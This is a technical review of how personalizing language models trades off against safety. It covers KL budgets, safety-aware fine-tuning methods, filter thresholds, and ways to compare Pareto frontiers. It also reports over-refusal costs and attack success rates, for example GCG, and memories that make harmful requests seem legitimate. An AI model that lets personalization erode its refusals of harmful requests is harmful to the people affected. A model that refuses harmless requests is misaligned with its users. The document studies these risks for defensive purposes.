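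A researcher can estimate the whole curve without training anything. They draw many responses from the base model, score each one and weight it by exp(r/λ). The weighted average reward minus the unweighted average estimates the gain, and a similar calculation gives the KL. The same responses can be reused for every λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 responses per prompt were enough for most of the curve, though low values of λ need more because a few high-scoring responses receive most of the weight.

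This could remove much of the computation needed to trace a curve for each user, because every curve would use the same base-model responses and only the rewards would change.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then compared the limit with best-of-N and three training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) on two tasks, neither personalized. The safety task used Zephyr-7B and prompts written to elicit harmful answers. The summarization task used the much smaller Pythia-1B and Reddit posts. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that generate responses during training and reinforce those with high rewards. DPO (direct preference optimization) needs no separate reward model. The researchers tried between 13 and 18 settings per task for each training method. The table shows the largest reward gain at any KL in the range they examined.

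| Method | Safety | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | at most 0.214 (noisy) |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

GRPO achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain on both tasks, and DPO about 60%. Sweeping the KL budget with either method traces that method's curve, which may lie well below the best achievable curve. If fit is disappointing at some budget, the cause may be the training method rather than the budget.

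The near-perfect result for best-of-N in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. An estimate from 10,000 responses can't give a KL above log 10,000 (9.21), and the curve for the safety task ends at 9.14. At that end, almost all the weight falls on the highest-scoring response in the sample. Best-of-N with N = 10,000 also picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 responses, so the two figures had to be close, and the true limit could be higher. The rest of the curve is better evidence because the estimate had stabilized there, and best-of-N still stayed on or near the limit. Best-of-N is impractical at the high-KL end because it requires generating thousands of responses per request, but it is still useful for comparison.

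Because the reward in the safety task was itself a safety score, the experiment measured how much safety a method can add within a KL budget, not how much safety a model retains when the reward reflects one person's taste.

### A KL budget is not a safety budget

The painkiller example shows that KL and safety are only loosely connected. The first four rows below show the base model and the best policies for the user's reward alone. For the last row, the developer adds twice the safety score to the user's reward, which gives A, B and C combined rewards of 2, 3 and 2.

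| Reward | λ | KL | Fit | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| User | 3.3 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| User | 1 | 0.32 | 1.35 | 0.47 |
| User | 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
| User + 2 × safety | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

When the model is trained only on the user's reward, a larger KL budget reduces safety. The model in the last row has a KL of 0.45, yet it is much safer than the model with a KL of 0.32 and beats the base model on both fit and safety. Its fit is 0.90, compared with 1.35 for the model with a KL of 0.32, so a fairer comparison is with the model in the second row, which also has a fit of 0.90. The last-row model is the safer of these two, although its KL from the base model is about 15 times as large.

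The extra distance comes from moving probability to response B, which is safe and which this user likes reasonably well. That move adds to the KL in the same way as a move toward C, so a small budget prevents both.

A KL budget limits the loss of safety, but only weakly. By Pinsker's inequality, a safety score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than √(KL/2). At a KL of 0.32 this allows a loss of 0.40, close to the actual loss of 0.33. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05, the developer would need a budget of 0.005, which in this example would raise fit only from 0.70 to about 0.78. Above a KL of 2 the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, and the curve for the safety task above extends past a KL of 9.

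An average KL, like an average safety loss, can hide serious failures. An average of 0.1 over all prompts is compatible with a KL of 10 on one prompt in a hundred. A KL measured only on everyday requests leaves out harmful ones, so a study should report KL on its safety prompts separately.

### Predicting the change in safety

What matters for safety is whether the responses this user prefers are also the unsafe ones. A second theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues makes this precise, because it allows the measured score to differ from the optimized reward. Write s(y) for the safety of a response. Then:

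change in safety = covariance, over base-model responses, of s(y) and exp(r(y)/λ)/Z

The second quantity is the factor by which optimization multiplies a response's probability. At λ = 1, the factors for A, B and C are 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65. C, the only unsafe response, has the largest factor, so the covariance is negative. Its value, −0.33, equals the change in safety from 0.80 to 0.47.

When λ is high, the change in safety is roughly the covariance of safety and user reward, divided by λ. In the example, that covariance is −0.26, so the predicted loss at λ = 3.3 is 0.08, close to the actual loss of 0.09. If a user prefers the safer responses, the covariance is positive, and light personalization should make the model safer for them.

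Cho and colleagues use the same identity to study safety after reinforcement learning on math and code, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If correctness and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and average safety doesn't change, however low λ is. Neither paper applies the identity to one user's reward. We do so here, and nobody has yet tested the resulting predictions on real users.

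The experiments by Cho and colleagues fit the theory on average. Across several models and five sets of unsafe prompts, the harmful-response rate was 3 points lower after reinforcement learning than before. In two models fine-tuned on worked solutions instead, it was 25 points higher. Cho and colleagues trained their own 7B models with a KL penalty of only 0.0001, so a strict budget probably doesn't explain why those models stayed safe, although early stopping also limited how far they moved.

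Individual results varied more. On the largest set of prompts, the rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7% for a 32B model and fell from 62.6% to 38% for a 7B math model. Independence is also much less plausible for personal taste, such as a dislike of warnings, than for arithmetic.

The prediction has two weak points in practice. The first is that a sample of base-model responses can miss rare unsafe ones. Suppose the base model gives an unsafe response once in 10,000 tries, and the user's reward for it is 5 points higher than for anything else. At λ = 0.5, the best policy would give that response 69% of the time. A sample of 1,000 base-model responses has a 90% chance of missing it, and the estimate would then show no loss of safety. For prompts where failure is serious, the researcher should add known unsafe responses to the sample, weighted by their probability under the base model.

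The other weak point is the reward. People's recorded choices are mostly between two ordinary answers and seldom between an answer and a refusal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that when training compares responses only within separate groups, the learned reward can rank responses correctly within each group and still be wrong by any amount about one group relative to the other. A per-user reward model trained on such choices may therefore have no sound basis for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer, or the reverse.

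Optimization magnifies the error. If the model overrates a response by 1 point, that response becomes 2.7 times too likely relative to correctly rated ones at λ = 1 and about 150 times too likely at λ = 0.2. Averaging several reward models helps only with errors that they don't share, and models trained on the same person's choices would share this one. As λ falls, the user may also like the responses less even while the learned reward keeps rising, so fit should be measured on choices held out from training.

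### Aiming the KL penalty at safety

An ordinary KL penalty restricts harmless and harmful changes alike, but a developer can limit it to cases where safety is at stake. Two studies have tried this for general fine-tuning on data that include harmful examples, but neither adapts a model to an individual user.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the model's KL divergence from the original only on a small set of harmful prompts with safe responses, leaving its behavior on other prompts free to change. When a training step for the user's task would increase this penalty, *SafeGrad* also removes the part of the step that conflicts with reducing it.

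The usual alternative to the KL penalty is cross-entropy, which trains the model to reproduce the written refusals word by word. With ten safety examples, the harmful-response rate was 4.6% with the KL penalty and 31.5% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy needed at least 100 examples to reach a rate similar to the KL penalty's. This is probably because each example carries far more information under the KL penalty, which uses the original model's probability for every word in its vocabulary, while cross-entropy uses only one correct next word at each position. The KL penalty would most benefit a developer who has few safety examples for a particular user's sensitive topics.

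The KL version used almost twice as much GPU memory and time as the cross-entropy version because it also has to run the original model. Yi and colleagues also take the KL in the opposite direction from the one used so far. They average over the original model's probabilities, KL(π₀‖π), which suits the goal of keeping refusals because it heavily penalizes the new model for dropping a response that the original often gave.

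They also varied the weight on the safety term from 0.5 to 100. The harmful-response rate fell from 4.4% to a low of 3.4%, and accuracy at classifying film reviews went from 93.9% to 92.8%. With 1,000 test prompts, a one-point difference in the harmful-response rate could easily be chance. Most of the benefit was already present at a weight of 0.5, so we can learn little from these settings about the shape of the frontier between that weight and no protection.

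Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, choose which tokens to constrain, a token being the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. They observe that a uniform KL penalty lets safety slip if it is weak and stops the model from learning its task if it is strong. Their method, PACT, uses harmful questions to compare a model before and after safety training, and picks the 50 tokens whose probability the training raised most, including "cannot", "but" and "I". Artificially boosting these tokens in the model without safety training cut its harmful-response rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens made almost no difference.

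PACT then penalizes KL divergence on those 50 tokens alone, with more weight on the more important ones. The reference probabilities come from the original model, which predicts each token from the training example so far. If the example contains a harmful answer, the beginning of that answer makes the original model less likely to refuse, so copying its probabilities does little to protect safety. PACT therefore mixes in probabilities that the original model computes without the user's prompt.

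Wang and colleagues added these parts one at a time while fine-tuning a model to classify news, with 10% harmful data. Each row of the table adds one part to the row above.

| KL penalty | Accuracy | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| On the full vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| On 50 safety tokens only | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| With more weight on important tokens | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| With the corrected reference | 88.7% | 10.5% |
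| With less correction late in the response | 89.1% | 13.5% |

The paper's title attributes the improvement to the few tokens, but restricting the penalty to them lowered the rate by only 4 points on this test, while the corrected reference lowered it by 41. Because the additions are cumulative, the table doesn't show how well the corrected reference would work with a penalty on the full vocabulary. It might do nearly as well. Either way, the choice of reference seems to matter at least as much as the size of the penalty.

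The result for clean data is more relevant to personalization, since most people's preferences contain few or no harmful examples. On this data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful-response rate only from 7% to 8% and reached an accuracy of 90.9%. PACT had a rate of 6% and an accuracy of 88.6%. Neither dominates the other, and because ordinary fine-tuning loses so little safety here, many developers would reasonably prefer its extra accuracy. Training on data from a user who consistently dislikes refusals could have effects more like those of the harmful mixtures, but neither study tested such data.

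### KL spent before personalization begins

A KL budget measures distance from the base model, but how much safety models retain at a given distance depends on how the developer made the base model safe. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models for safety, fine-tuned them on other tasks and plotted the remaining safety against the KL used in fine-tuning. Safety fell as KL grew, and at a KL of about 0.3 per token, helpfulness collapsed as well.

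That figure is an average per token, whereas the budgets discussed so far are per response. Over a response of 200 tokens, 0.3 per token adds up to about 60. A comparison of budgets from two papers can be off by a factor of hundreds if one budget is per token and the other is per response.

FRPO is a safety training method that prepares a model for later changes. Ordinary training maximizes the current model's average safety reward, while FRPO maximizes the lowest average reward that any model within a chosen KL distance of it could have. In practice, FRPO gives extra weight to the model's worst responses, so a consistently safe model does better than one with a similar average but occasional bad failures.

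During fine-tuning on general instructions, the ordinary model had a higher safety reward than the FRPO model at small KL, but a lower one as KL grew. Which base model is better for personalization therefore depends on the KL budget, and a comparison at one small KL would have picked the model that does worse at larger KL. The FRPO model did not stay safer by learning less, since Mistral scored 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with ordinary training after fine-tuning on math.

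How much KL is allowed during safety training also matters. That stage has its own penalty for moving away from the model it started with. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that lowering this penalty, which lets the model move further, helped FRPO find solutions that kept more safety through later fine-tuning. They show this for their own method, and it may not hold for ordinary safety training. A developer who keeps KL low at every stage may therefore produce a base model that loses its safety more easily once personalization starts.

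## Tracing a frontier by varying a filter threshold

A filter scores individual items and acts only on those past a cut-off, the filter threshold, whereas a safety weight or a KL budget restrains the whole adaptation. Varying the threshold produces a series of operating points. The filter can sit in four places.

| Items | What the filter scores | What happens past the cut-off | What the user loses |
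|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | How much each example is likely to weaken safety | The developer drops the example | Preferences that only those examples recorded |
| Weight changes | How closely each layer's change follows the directions of earlier safety training | If the score is too low, a projection removes the part that doesn't follow them | Some of what the layer learned about the user |
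| Memories | How relevant or how risky each memory is for the current request | The system withholds the memory or adds a warning | Answers that draw on their history |
| Outputs | How likely a drafted response is to be harmful | The system sends a refusal instead | The whole answer |

Sweeping the threshold takes much more computation for some filters than for others. A data filter needs a new training run for every cut-off, while a test on weight changes needs one training run per user and then only new evaluations. An output classifier needs the least computation, because a researcher can record the scores once and work out the result of any cut-off afterwards.

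### A sweep over 1,000 responses

Suppose a personalized model has drafted 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful and 900 harmless. A classifier gives each response a harm score from 0 to 1, and the system blocks those at or above a threshold. The user rates the harmless responses 80 out of 100 on average. Fit is the average rating across all 900 harmless responses, with blocked ones counted as 0.

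| Cut-off | Harmful blocked (of 100) | Harmless blocked (of 900) | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 9 | 79.2 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 45 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 180 | 64 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.7 stops another 20 harmful responses and reduces fit by 3.2 points. Lowering it further to 0.5 stops only 10 more and reduces fit by another 12 points.

Such a sweep is usually plotted as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items caught by mistake. The three cut-offs give 60% against 1%, 80% against 5% and 90% against 20%. In this example the frontier is the ROC curve flipped from left to right, because fit equals 80 × (1 − share of harmless responses blocked).

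That formula assumes that the user values the blocked harmless responses as much as the rest. If a nurse most values frank answers about medication and the classifier blocks those first, fit falls faster than the ROC curve suggests. The ROC curve also doesn't measure the quality of the delivered answers, so a well-personalized model and a poorly personalized one can have the same curve.

Both curves move in steps. Lowering the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.69 changes nothing unless some response scores in between. Each additional harmful response caught raises the share caught by one point, and each additional harmless one lowers fit by about 0.09. A classifier that gives only five different scores has at most six operating points, however many cut-offs the researcher tries. Choosing at random between two neighboring cut-offs gives results between theirs on average but, like random mixing of two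 models, is weak against people who retry.

### When the mix of requests changes

If only 10 of the 1,000 responses are harmful, the ROC curve doesn't change, because it plots the share of each group that the filter blocks. But at a cut-off of 0.7, the filter now blocks 8 harmful responses and about 50 harmless ones, instead of 80 and 45, so a cut-off that was reasonable for the first mix may be far too strict for the second.

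*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) tests models together with their safety filters. It weights jailbreak attempts, harmful requests and ordinary queries by how often they occur in the training data, and gives a blocked response the best possible score for harmlessness and the worst for helpfulness. For personalization, the weights should come from the user's own requests, which may be very different from the average.

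Changing the kind of request moves the ROC curve itself. Suppose 300 of the 900 harmless responses concern medicine, and the filter at 0.7 blocks 39 of these and 6 of the other 600. With the same classifier and cut-off, a user who asks only about medicine loses 13% of their harmless answers and has a fit of 69.6, while a user who never asks about it loses 1% and has a fit of 79.2.

The choice of harmful prompts matters just as much. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) varies the cut-off of a request filter that uses a classifier called Jev. The mean harm score was 0.98 for AdvBench, a common set of blatantly harmful prompts, and 0.87 for the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which are harder to classify. Almost no AdvBench prompt got an answer over a wide range of cut-offs, while the result on XSTest depended much more on the cut-off. A researcher who tested only AdvBench might conclude that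 a lenient filter protects as well as a strict one.

### HyperSafe and Llama Guard 4 at a single setting

We learn little about a classifier from a good result at one cut-off if the test contains only harmful prompts. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to a fine-tuned model to compute a harm score from the model's activations on a prompt. The system refuses any prompt that scores above 0.5. It judges the request before the model has written anything, but the same trade-off applies. A second network generates the small one from a sample of the model's activations, so a new fine-tuned model needs no safety training of its own. That would be useful to a developer with thousands of personalized models, although the experiments used models fine-tuned on general tasks.

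Aliev and colleagues compare HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier with 12 billion parameters, on three sets of harmful prompts. The figures are the harmful-response rates they report.

| Classifier | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.5% | 6.7% | 53.6% |
| HyperSafe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A system that refused every request would score zero on all three. The comparison doesn't include the share of harmless prompts each classifier blocks, so HyperSafe may be better at separating harmful from harmless requests, or it may just be stricter. Llama Guard 4 might catch as many harmful requests with a lower cut-off. A fair test would first set both classifiers to block the same share of harmless prompts.

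The BeaverTails column also seems to mix two measures, because the 53.6% is probably the share of prompts that Llama Guard 4 failed to flag, whereas HyperSafe's figure is based on harmful responses. Even without a filter, the fine-tuned models gave harmful responses to 22.4% of these prompts on average and never to more than 41.7%, and a filter that replaces answers with refusals can't raise that rate. Aliev and colleagues also point out that HyperSafe trained on other prompts from BeaverTails.

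HyperSafe's accuracy results give some indirect evidence of over-blocking. Prompts that pass the filter go to the unchanged model, so any loss of accuracy must come from blocked prompts. Across 12 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, average accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 68.5%, but it fell from 94.1% to 90.6% on AG News, a news classification task, and from 37.8% to 34.4% on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions. If the blocked prompts were of typical difficulty, HyperSafe refused about 4% of the news prompts and 9% of the Dolly prompts.

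In an ablation, Aliev and colleagues removed the part of the training loss that teaches the generated classifier to let harmless prompts through. Average accuracy on four tasks fell from 61.6% to 48.9%, while the harmful-response rate fell from 0.1% to 0.0%. An evaluation using only harmful prompts would therefore rate the much worse classifier as slightly better.

### Filtering the user's training data

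With a fixed set of drafts, a stricter output filter blocks everything a looser one blocks, so the number of harmful responses delivered can only fall or stay the same. A data filter has no such guarantee, because each cut-off produces a different model.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports a sweep of this kind for general fine-tuning, comparing two filters on the data used to train Llama 3.2 1B. One filter uses a language model to judge the content of each example. The other uses gradients, which indicate how training on an example would change the model. The table gives the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful prompt.

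| Share of data removed | Judge filter | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Both filters help at first and then stop helping, so a researcher who tried only 0% and 40% would have concluded that neither works. With standard errors of about 1.5 points, the judge filter's early improvement could be noise, but the gradient filter's fall and later rise are too large for that. According to the paper, the filters stop helping because they run out of examples that weaken safety and start removing harmless-looking ones that support it. A model trained on 60% of the data is also unlikely to fit its user better than one trained on 80%, so the strictest setting is probably dominated.

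Removing a fixed share of examples suits some users badly. *DataShield* (2026) always removes the riskiest 20%, but the amount of safety that filtering can preserve varies by model. Training on the full Alpaca instruction set barely affected Llama 3's safety but severely damaged Qwen2.5's. The benefit must also vary by user. Someone whose recorded choices are all about recipes would lose a fifth of them for no benefit. A threshold on the risk score would keep that person's data and remove more from someone who consistently prefers answers without warnings, although those choices may be what makes the second person's preferences distinctive.

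*GradShield* (2026) instead searches for a cut-off for each user's data. The procedure first fine-tunes on all the data and stops if the model is safe enough. Otherwise it scores the examples, drops those past a trial cut-off, trains again and tests both safety and usefulness. Each failure narrows the range of cut-offs, and if no model passes within a set number of rounds, the provider rejects the request. The search needs only one acceptable cut-off, but the models it trains along the way could also serve as points on a curve. Narrowing the range works best if stricter filtering always makes the model safer. Where safety rises and then falls, as in the table above, the search could discard the range that contains the best cut-off.

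### Projecting weight changes

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, apply the threshold after training, to the weight changes in an adapter. For each layer they build a projection from the same alignment direction that AsFT uses. The projection keeps the part of a weight change that lies along the directions safety training used. The score is the cosine similarity between the layer's change and its projected version:

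- if the similarity is below τ, the projected version replaces the change
- otherwise the layer keeps its change as it is

At τ = 0 the method projects no layers, and raising τ makes it project more. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that the method can project at most 64 layers in Llama-2, so a sweep can produce no more than 65 different models. It also finds that, as expected, low thresholds preserve performance on the new task but limit the gain in safety.

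Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues, using 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. At τ = 0.35, Safe LoRA projected seven layers. The harmful-response rate fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score, which measures word overlap with a reference, fell only from 50.7 to 49.8. Results were mixed on data without harmful examples, which are closer to what most users would supply. For Llama-2, Safe LoRA reduced the harmful-response rate from 9.7% to 3.9% and slightly raised the summary score. For Llama-3, the rate hardly changed (7.3% to 7.0%) and the score fell from 49.0 to 47.6.

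They also adjusted the setting to the data, projecting 7, 18 and 34 layers when harmful examples made up 10%, 30% and 50% of the training set. A developer adapting a model to a new user won't know the share of harmful examples in advance.

Nor does a good value of τ carry over from one setup to another. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) runs Safe LoRA with thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95 for different domains, far above 0.35. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tried four values on a Mistral model that they had trained on three tasks in turn:

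| τ | Harmful responses (of 240) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 186 | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 175 | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 186 | 77.5% |
| 1.0 | 121 | 50.4% |

The dip at 0.3 is small enough to be chance. The real change occurs somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0, where there are no measurements. At 1.0 the method projects every layer, and the rate is close to the base model's 52.1%. That could mean the projection removed only the unsafe changes or that it undid most of the training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure task performance after projection, so the sweep shows how safety varies with the threshold but not how fit does.

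A cut-off can also determine which weights training may change. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze the weights most relevant to safety in Llama-2-7B. Attacks on the fine-tuned model succeeded 53.8% of the time with nothing frozen, 34.0% with a tenth of the weights frozen, 21.4% with three tenths and 18.4% with half. They then rewrote the weights in a different coordinate system that concentrates safety information in fewer numbers. Freezing a tenth of the rewritten weights lowered the rate to 14.7%, which is below the rate from freezing half of the original weights.

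### Choosing which memories reach the prompt

An assistant with memory already filters its memories to some extent, because it gives the model only some of what it has stored. Guo and colleagues built the test set PS-Bench to study harmless memories. It covers five memory systems on five models, with each system retrieving three memories per request. Averaged over the models, the harmful-response rate was 13% without memory. It was 22% with Mem0, which stores abstract summaries, and 25% to 26% with the other four, including A-Mem and MemOS, which retrieve detailed episodes. Mem0 had the lowest rate of the five on every model except GPT-4o, where A-Mem had a lower rate.

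The five systems are different designs rather than one design at five settings, and they store, search and phrase memories differently, so the results can't isolate the effect of detail. Guo and colleagues measured how well three of the systems recalled past conversations, but not Mem0, whose summaries may have preserved some safety by leaving out useful detail.

They did sweep one setting within a design, the number of memories retrieved. The table shows harmful-response rates for GPT-4o-mini.

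| Memories in the prompt | LDAgent | MemOS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 25.1% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 29.4% |
| 10 | 31.2% | 31.9% |

The rate rises steadily, but a single memory already accounts for a quarter to a third of the increase. Systems retrieve the most relevant memory first, and for a harmful request that memory is likely to share the request's theme and make the request look innocent. A stricter relevance cut-off therefore withholds the less dangerous memories first, so filtering by a risk score should work better.

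Guo and colleagues tested something similar. A detector flags memories that might make the request seem legitimate, and the system keeps them but adds a reminder not to treat them as justification. With MemOS, the harmful-response rate fell from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the rate without memory, and recall of past conversations improved slightly. With A-Mem, the rate fell from 29.7% to 24.1%, but recall got clearly worse.

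The recall test may miss a more serious loss. Under the instructions for writing the reminder, expressions of hopelessness call for a refusal first, then gentle redirection. Yet in the PENGUIN experiments, information about a user's mental health raised the safety score most. A system that refuses more often when someone is in distress could lose this benefit and still score well on both tests Guo and colleagues used.

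### Over-refusal as a hidden cost

A harmful-response rate doesn't measure how many legitimate requests a stricter cut-off rejects, and an ordinary fit score may not either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed examples of safe behavior into Mistral's training data, which cut the harmful-response rate from 69.6% to 1.0% and left scores on the tasks the model was learning about the same. But refusals rose from 3.9% to 66.4% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

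Safe LoRA showed a similar trade-off on Llama-3. At τ = 0.5 it reduced the harmful-response rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. The base model had refused 72.4% of those prompts, so the projection partly restored over-refusal that fine-tuning had removed. A sweep should therefore include the base model's over-refusal rate, so that readers can tell whether the problem is new or was already present before fine-tuning.

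The refusal rate also depends on the choice of prompts. The same base model refused only 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Neither figure predicts what a particular user will experience, and even an average over that user's requests can hide a serious loss. If 2% of a user's questions are sensitive and the filter blocks half of those, their average fit falls by only about 1%, but they lose half the answers on the subject where they may need them most.

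## What it takes to show that one technique dominates another

Dominance is a relation between two operating points, but researchers usually want to compare two techniques, each with many points. When they report a "better trade-off", they may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| One setting of A beats one setting of B | Both scores for both settings, from the same users and the same prompts |
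| A's curve lies above B's everywhere | Several settings of each technique across the whole range of fit, with every point of B matched or beaten by a point of A |
| A's curve is better in part of the range | The same evidence, for a range of fit that the researchers chose before they saw the results |
| A has the higher summary score | The formula, any reference point it uses, and the ranking under other reasonable reference points |

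All four also need differences too large to be noise.

### From points to curves

*SafeSeek* (2026) compares one setting of its method with one setting of ordinary fine-tuning, in general rather than per-user training. The method finds the parts of a model that produce safe behavior and uses them to protect that behavior during training. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on helpfulness data gave harmless responses to 93.8% of AdvBench prompts and solved 72.3% of the math problems in GSM8K. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 89.8% and 71.3%, so the new method's point dominates. But comparing one setting of each method can't rule out that a lighter round of ordinary fine-tuning would have reached the same point.

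The base model's scores were 94.5% and 72.5%, which dominate both fine-tuned models. Neither score therefore shows what the fine-tuning achieved.

To support a claim about whole curves, a researcher must decide what lies between the measured points. Fonseca and Fleming (1996), in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*, advise against joining the points with a smooth curve. The real frontier may not be smooth, and nobody has found settings that produce the values in between. They instead draw a staircase that bounds all the outcomes that at least one measured point matches or beats.

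Take two invented techniques, with fit listed first. A has the points (60, 95) and (70, 85), and B has (65, 93) and (72, 80). The best choice depends on how much fit the developer needs:

| Fit required | Safety with A | Safety with B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 | 95 | 93 |
| Above 60, up to 65 | 85 | 93 |
| Above 65, up to 70 | 85 | 80 |
| Above 70, up to 72 | Not reached | 80 |

The lead changes three times, so neither technique dominates the other. Testing only at a required fit of 62 would favor B, and testing only at 68 would favor A.

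A new technique should also beat the random-mixing line between A's two settings. For example, neither setting dominates a point at (65, 89), but that point lies just below the line, which passes through (65, 90).

Dominance becomes rarer as the number of scores grows. *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation* (Islam, 2026) compared ways of making persuasive messages about climate change and vaccination fairer across age groups and genders. The messages were tailored to demographic groups rather than individuals. No method was best on all five measures, four of which measured disparity and one how well the messages suited their audience. Some methods reduced disparities more, while others kept more personalization.

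A lack of dominance is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it may seem. If two methods were equally good and chance decided each of five independent scores, one of them would win all five in only 1 of 16 comparisons on average. We should therefore expect that neither of two similar methods will dominate the other, even when the goals don't conflict.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume turns a set of operating points into one number. The researcher picks a reference point that is worse than all of them and draws a rectangle from it to each point. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once.

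From a reference point of (50, 70), A's point at (60, 95) covers 10 × 25 = 250. Its point at (70, 85) adds a strip 10 wide and 15 high, for a total of 400. The same calculation for B gives 345 + 70 = 415. Raising the reference safety from 70 to 79 reverses the ranking:

| Reference point | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 70) | 400 | 415 |
| (50, 79) | 220 | 217 |

The reversal happens because B has the higher maximum fit. Lowering the reference safety by one point adds 22 to B's area (72 − 50) but only 20 to A's, so B has the larger area whenever the reference safety is below 77.5. Lowering the reference fit helps A instead, because A has the higher maximum safety.

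*Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar example, in which the areas are 44 and 40 from one reference point and 48 and 49 from another.

Some papers on language models set the reference point from their own results. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) uses the worst values from any of its experiments. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) takes the worst score of any method on each objective and subtracts a tenth of the range. Both papers balance general objectives and do not fit individual users.

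Under the second rule, the reference point for A and B is (58.8, 78.5), and B wins by 100.4 to 84.8. Adding a third technique with a single point at (50, 90) reverses this ranking. The third technique is worse on both scores than the safer settings of A and B, so nobody would use it, but including it moves the reference fit to 47.8, and A then wins by 266.3 to 259.9.

The reference point should reflect what the developer wants. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) recommends a distant point for people who care most about the extremes of the frontier, since it gives those extremes more weight. For personalization, a sensible choice might be the base model's fit and the lowest safety the developer would accept, so that points below that safety level don't count. The researcher should fix these values before the experiment and report how changing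 them affects the ranking.

If one set of points dominates another, it has the larger hypervolume, as *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) explains. But a larger hypervolume does not prove dominance, because A and B can swap places in the hypervolume ranking without either dominating the other.

### Why no single number can settle it

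Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, call one set of points better than another if it matches or beats every point in the other and the two sets are not identical. They prove that no score computed for each set separately can always show whether one is better, and neither can any finite combination of such scores, such as one for closeness to the true frontier and another for spread.

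The proof is a counting argument. On a downward-sloping line, no point dominates another, so any set of points from that line is a possible frontier. Zitzler and colleagues show that a perfect combination of scores would have to give different values to any two different sets. But there are more such sets than finite lists of numbers, just as there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so at least two different sets must share all their values.

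The theorem does not hold when the number of points has a fixed maximum, and real experiments have few points. For that case, the paper constructs a perfect indicator by interleaving the digits of all the scores into one long number. This indicator has no practical use because it only stores the data in another form and doesn't measure how much better one set is than another.

A higher hypervolume therefore shows only that the other set is not better, and the two sets may still be incomparable. Averages over benchmarks need similar care. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), a study of safety training in general, reports an average gain but treats the individual benchmark scores as its main evidence.

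Zitzler and colleagues recommend measures that compare two sets directly. One version of their ε-indicator gives the smallest amount that, added to both scores of every point in A, would make A match or beat every point in B. For the invented techniques, this amount is 5, and it is also 5 with A and B exchanged. Neither technique is better, because that would require a value of zero or less in one direction and a positive value in the other. Comparing six techniques this way requires a table of 30 values instead of six.

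### How noisy a safety score is

A's safest setting scores 95 and B's scores 93. Suppose each figure is the percentage of 200 harmful prompts that drew a safe response. The standard error of A's score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 points. For the difference between two separately tested models it is about 2.4 points, so a gap of less than about 4.6 points could easily be chance. Hypervolume inherits this noise. If A's safest setting scored 1.5 points higher, its area from (50, 70) would rise by 15, which is its entire deficit against B.

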